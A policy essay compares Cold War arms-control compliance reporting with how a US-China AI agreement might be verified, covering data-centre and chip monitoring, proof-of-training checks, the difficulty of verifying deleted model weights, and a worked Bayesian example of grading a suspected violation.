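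Senate Republicans tried to block the Iran deal in September 2015 and got 58 votes, two short of the 60 they needed to end debate. Trump certified the deal twice in 2017 and then refused on 13 October. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, and Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, had said Iran was in technical compliance. Trump accused Iran of several violations, but he formally refused under the fourth part of the test, on the ground that sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Congress let the 60 days pass without restoring the sanctions, and Trump left the deal in May 2018.

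The episode shows the problem with asking one question about both facts and policy. People who read that the president had refused to certify Iran's compliance could easily conclude that inspectors had caught Iran cheating. An AI law would work better if the intelligence agencies reported whether the parties were complying and the president separately said whether the agreement was still worth keeping.

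The short deadlines are worth copying because a company can train a large model in a few months. If a banned training run began in January 2028, the annual compliance report would cover it in April 2029 at the earliest, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

The Iran act's leverage is harder to copy. It came from sanctions that Congress had written and the president wanted to suspend. The nearest equivalent is American export controls on AI chips, which Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set by law rather than leave to the administration's talks with China. A law could forbid the president to loosen those controls unless he certified Chinese compliance, though no known bill does this. The threat of keeping the controls might also be weak. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the second-tier chips it was already allowed to buy, because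 it was trying to develop its own.

### What outsiders could observe

An AI agreement could limit several kinds of thing, and most of them are harder to see than the Krasnoyarsk radar.

| What the agreement limits | What another country could observe | Closest charge from the compliance reports |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Site, size, cooling equipment and power lines | Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Chips | Sales, factory output and sometimes location | Missiles hidden in storage at Plesetsk |
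| Training runs | Very little without access to the computers | Nuclear tests near 150 kilotons |
| Model weights | Nothing, until somebody uses or publishes the model | Biological weapons |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Almost nothing | None |

Data centres are the most like radars. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment can be used to estimate roughly how many chips it could hold. Epoch AI, a research group, has been using satellite photographs of cooling equipment since 2025 to estimate the capacity of the largest sites.

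Whether this helps depends on where an agreement sets the limit. Suppose that it caps any training run, the long computation that produces a model, at 10^27 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would do

10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

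Reaching the cap would take about 290,000 such chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 American homes. A site that large would be hard for satellites to miss.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a cap of 10^24 operations. The same arithmetic gives 290 chips and 400 kilowatts for this cap, an installation that would fit in an ordinary office building. The proposal therefore depends on tracking the chips and checking what they do. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

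Chips are small, but few companies can make the best ones, so sales and production records are a useful start. A bill by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would go further. It would require a way to track the location of advanced chips and make exporters report any that ended up in the wrong place or were tampered with. In September the bill was part of the defence bill package and was not yet law.

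One way to track a chip is to have a trusted computer send it a question and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip can be no more than

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. A quick answer to a computer in Texas would therefore prove that the chip was not in China.

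A count of chips in China would still have large gaps. Advanced American chips have reached China through third countries, as Roll Call reported, and the tracking rule would not apply to chips that Chinese companies design and make.

Inspectors would need some kind of access to a data centre to learn what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches that governments could eventually use. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistle-blower programmes. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

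Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how some of the technical checks could work. The chips would keep occasional records of the model during training, and the developer would keep a full history of the training, including the code and data. Inspectors would pick a few stretches at random, rerun them on computers they trusted, and check the results against the records. If the developer had secretly trained another model, the history would not account for all the work its chips had done. The Soviet Union never had to give this kind of access to its radar, and even the visitors in 1987 saw only the walls.

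Weights are worst of all for a compliance report. They are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are just a file. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte, and over a connection of 10 gigabits a second a copy takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Inspectors could check that a particular copy of a model was gone, but not that there were no others. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model could therefore never prove that it had, and the other side would probably need a defector or a careless user to prove that it had kept a copy.

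The one military promise that Bessent has described is almost as hard to verify. An officer approves a strike inside a command post, where the other government can't observe it, and an officer who approves every suggestion in two seconds is still "involved". Unless the two governments agreed to keep and exchange records of these decisions, the compliance report could state little except that the United States had no evidence either way.

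### When a civilian use looks like a banned one

Soviet officials said for six years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. The owner of a suspicious data centre could more plausibly say that its chips were answering customers' questions, because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, and the building looks the same from above.

American analysts could test this excuse, as they tested the Soviet one, if they had readings from inside the data centre. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange results, so traffic between them is very heavy, while traffic to the outside world is light. A service for customers sends a steady flow of answers out of the building and is usually busier by day. If the owner claimed to be running a popular chatbot but hardly any data left the site, the claim would be as weak as the Soviet one.

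But the operator can change this evidence, whereas the Soviet Union could not turn its radar around. The operator could generate fake traffic, or train models and serve customers in the same building. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding the good attempts, and most of that computing consists of generating answers, as it does for customers.

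An AI agreement could require each country to declare every large data centre, whatever its purpose. Analysts could then identify a violation from a photograph of an undeclared site, without determining what its chips were doing. The ABM Treaty also tried to avoid having to judge a facility's purpose, through its rules on radar sites.

### A hypothetical finding

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement in 2027 that requires each to declare every data centre with a capacity above 100 megawatts and to give notice of any training run above 10^27 operations. In 2028 American satellites photograph a site in western China that is missing from the Chinese declaration. Analysts estimate from its cooling equipment that it has a capacity of between 300 and 500 megawatts.

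The declaration rule is easy to apply here because the site's purpose does not matter and even the lowest estimate is three times the threshold. If Chinese officials do not correct the declaration when American diplomats raise the issue, the State Department can call the declaration a violation.

Compliance with the training rule is much harder to judge. In 100 days a site of this size could do between about 0.7 × 10^27 and 1.2 × 10^27 operations, so its capacity could be below or above the limit. The analysts face the same problem as the seismologists who measured Soviet tests close to 150 kilotons. They also have no evidence yet that the site trained anything.

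Suppose that they put the chance of an unannounced run over the limit at 30 per cent. The odds are then 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. A former engineer comes forward and describes such a run. If the analysts think that they would be four times as likely to hear this story if the run had happened as if it had not, they multiply the odds by four:

0.43 × 4 = 1.71, which is a chance of 1.71 ÷ 2.71 = 63 per cent.

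China then refuses a visit. A guilty government would almost certainly refuse, but an innocent one might also refuse, to protect its companies' secrets, so the analysts multiply the odds by only about 1.8. Finally, someone smuggles out training records that match the engineer's account, and the analysts multiply the odds by 20.

| Evidence | Chance of an unannounced run | Grade in 1980s terms | Grade today |
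|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 30% | "Ambiguous" | Compliance concern, or no entry |
| Engineer's account | 63% | "Likely" or "probable violation" | Compliance concern |
| Refused visit | 76% | "Probable violation" | Compliance concern |
| Training records | 98% | "Violation" | Violation |

The old reports never gave percentages for their grades, so the match is only a guess. But in this match, "compliance concern" covers everything from 30 to 76 per cent, so an AI report should give a range of probabilities as well as a grade.

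The multiplication is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the engineer had supplied the smuggled records, or had built his story around them, the 98 per cent would be far too high. American officials made the same kind of mistake with Soviet nuclear tests.

The published entry would therefore contain two findings on one building, and the less dramatic one, about the missing declaration, would be stronger. The law would also require the State Department to say what damage the United States had suffered, which would be hard to do if nobody outside China had seen the model.

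### Are such reports a good idea?

One reason for Congress to demand compliance reports is that sceptics are unlikely to support an agreement they cannot check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether governments can verify them. The Senate's debate on the INF Treaty gives this some support. But reports would reassure sceptics only if analysts could sometimes say with confidence that China was complying, and they couldn't do that for a rule on model weights or on human involvement in military decisions.

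A better argument is that the reports would force the administration to write the promises down. To judge whether China had kept the Shenzhen understanding, the State Department would have to choose between Bessent's two versions of it. It would also need a definition of "incident" before it could judge whether China had failed to report one. The administration might be vague on these points, but a vague official report would at least show Congress how little the two leaders had agreed on.

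The first argument against requiring such reports is that they could leak. The secret version of the 1984 report did, and a similar leak about AI could expose a spy inside a Chinese company or show China which signals to hide. Classified annexes would protect sources reasonably well, but the public would again have to take the charges on trust.

False alarms are a larger problem than they were in the 1980s, because there was one Krasnoyarsk radar and there may be hundreds of large data centres. Suppose that analysts watch 200 sites, two of which are breaking a rule, with a test that catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. They should expect

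2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alarms and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false ones,

so about 85 per cent of the sites they flag are innocent. If they apply a second, independent test of the same quality to the flagged sites, they are left with 1.6 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones, and a flagged site is probably guilty. This is an argument for checking twice before publishing, and Congress should avoid setting deadlines so short that the agencies cannot.

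Politicians would almost certainly use the reports for partisan ends. All 46 signatories of the two letters are Democrats, and they may well become less patient with an administration's account of its own deal as they gain influence after the midterm elections. A president who wanted to leave an agreement could use a refusal to certify, as Trump did in 2017. Congress cannot prevent such uses, but it can make them easier to spot by keeping the rule that the director of national intelligence must agree with the findings, which Trump's 2017 decision did not require.

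The objection that would probably matter most in Washington is that the government would have to vouch for American companies' conduct without the right to examine it, unless a law obliged them to report their training runs. The existing law makes the State Department judge American conduct too, which it can usually do by asking government agencies. But private companies train AI models, and the senators noted that the American scheme for testing models before their release is voluntary.

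Companies would resist such a law. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to drop Cotton's bill, arguing that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm. That bill mainly tracks exported chips, and a law that opened American data centres to Chinese inspectors would provoke much stronger opposition. Companies would reasonably fear losing trade secrets, since the code and methods that inspectors would need to see are their main assets.

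American companies have accepted foreign inspectors before. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a missile plant in Magna, Utah, under the INF Treaty, and the chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private plants under rules that protect trade secrets. But an AI company, unlike most chemical companies, may fear losing its whole business if an inspector remembers what was on a screen. Baker and colleagues studied only methods that would keep such information confidential, and engineers still have to build and test them.
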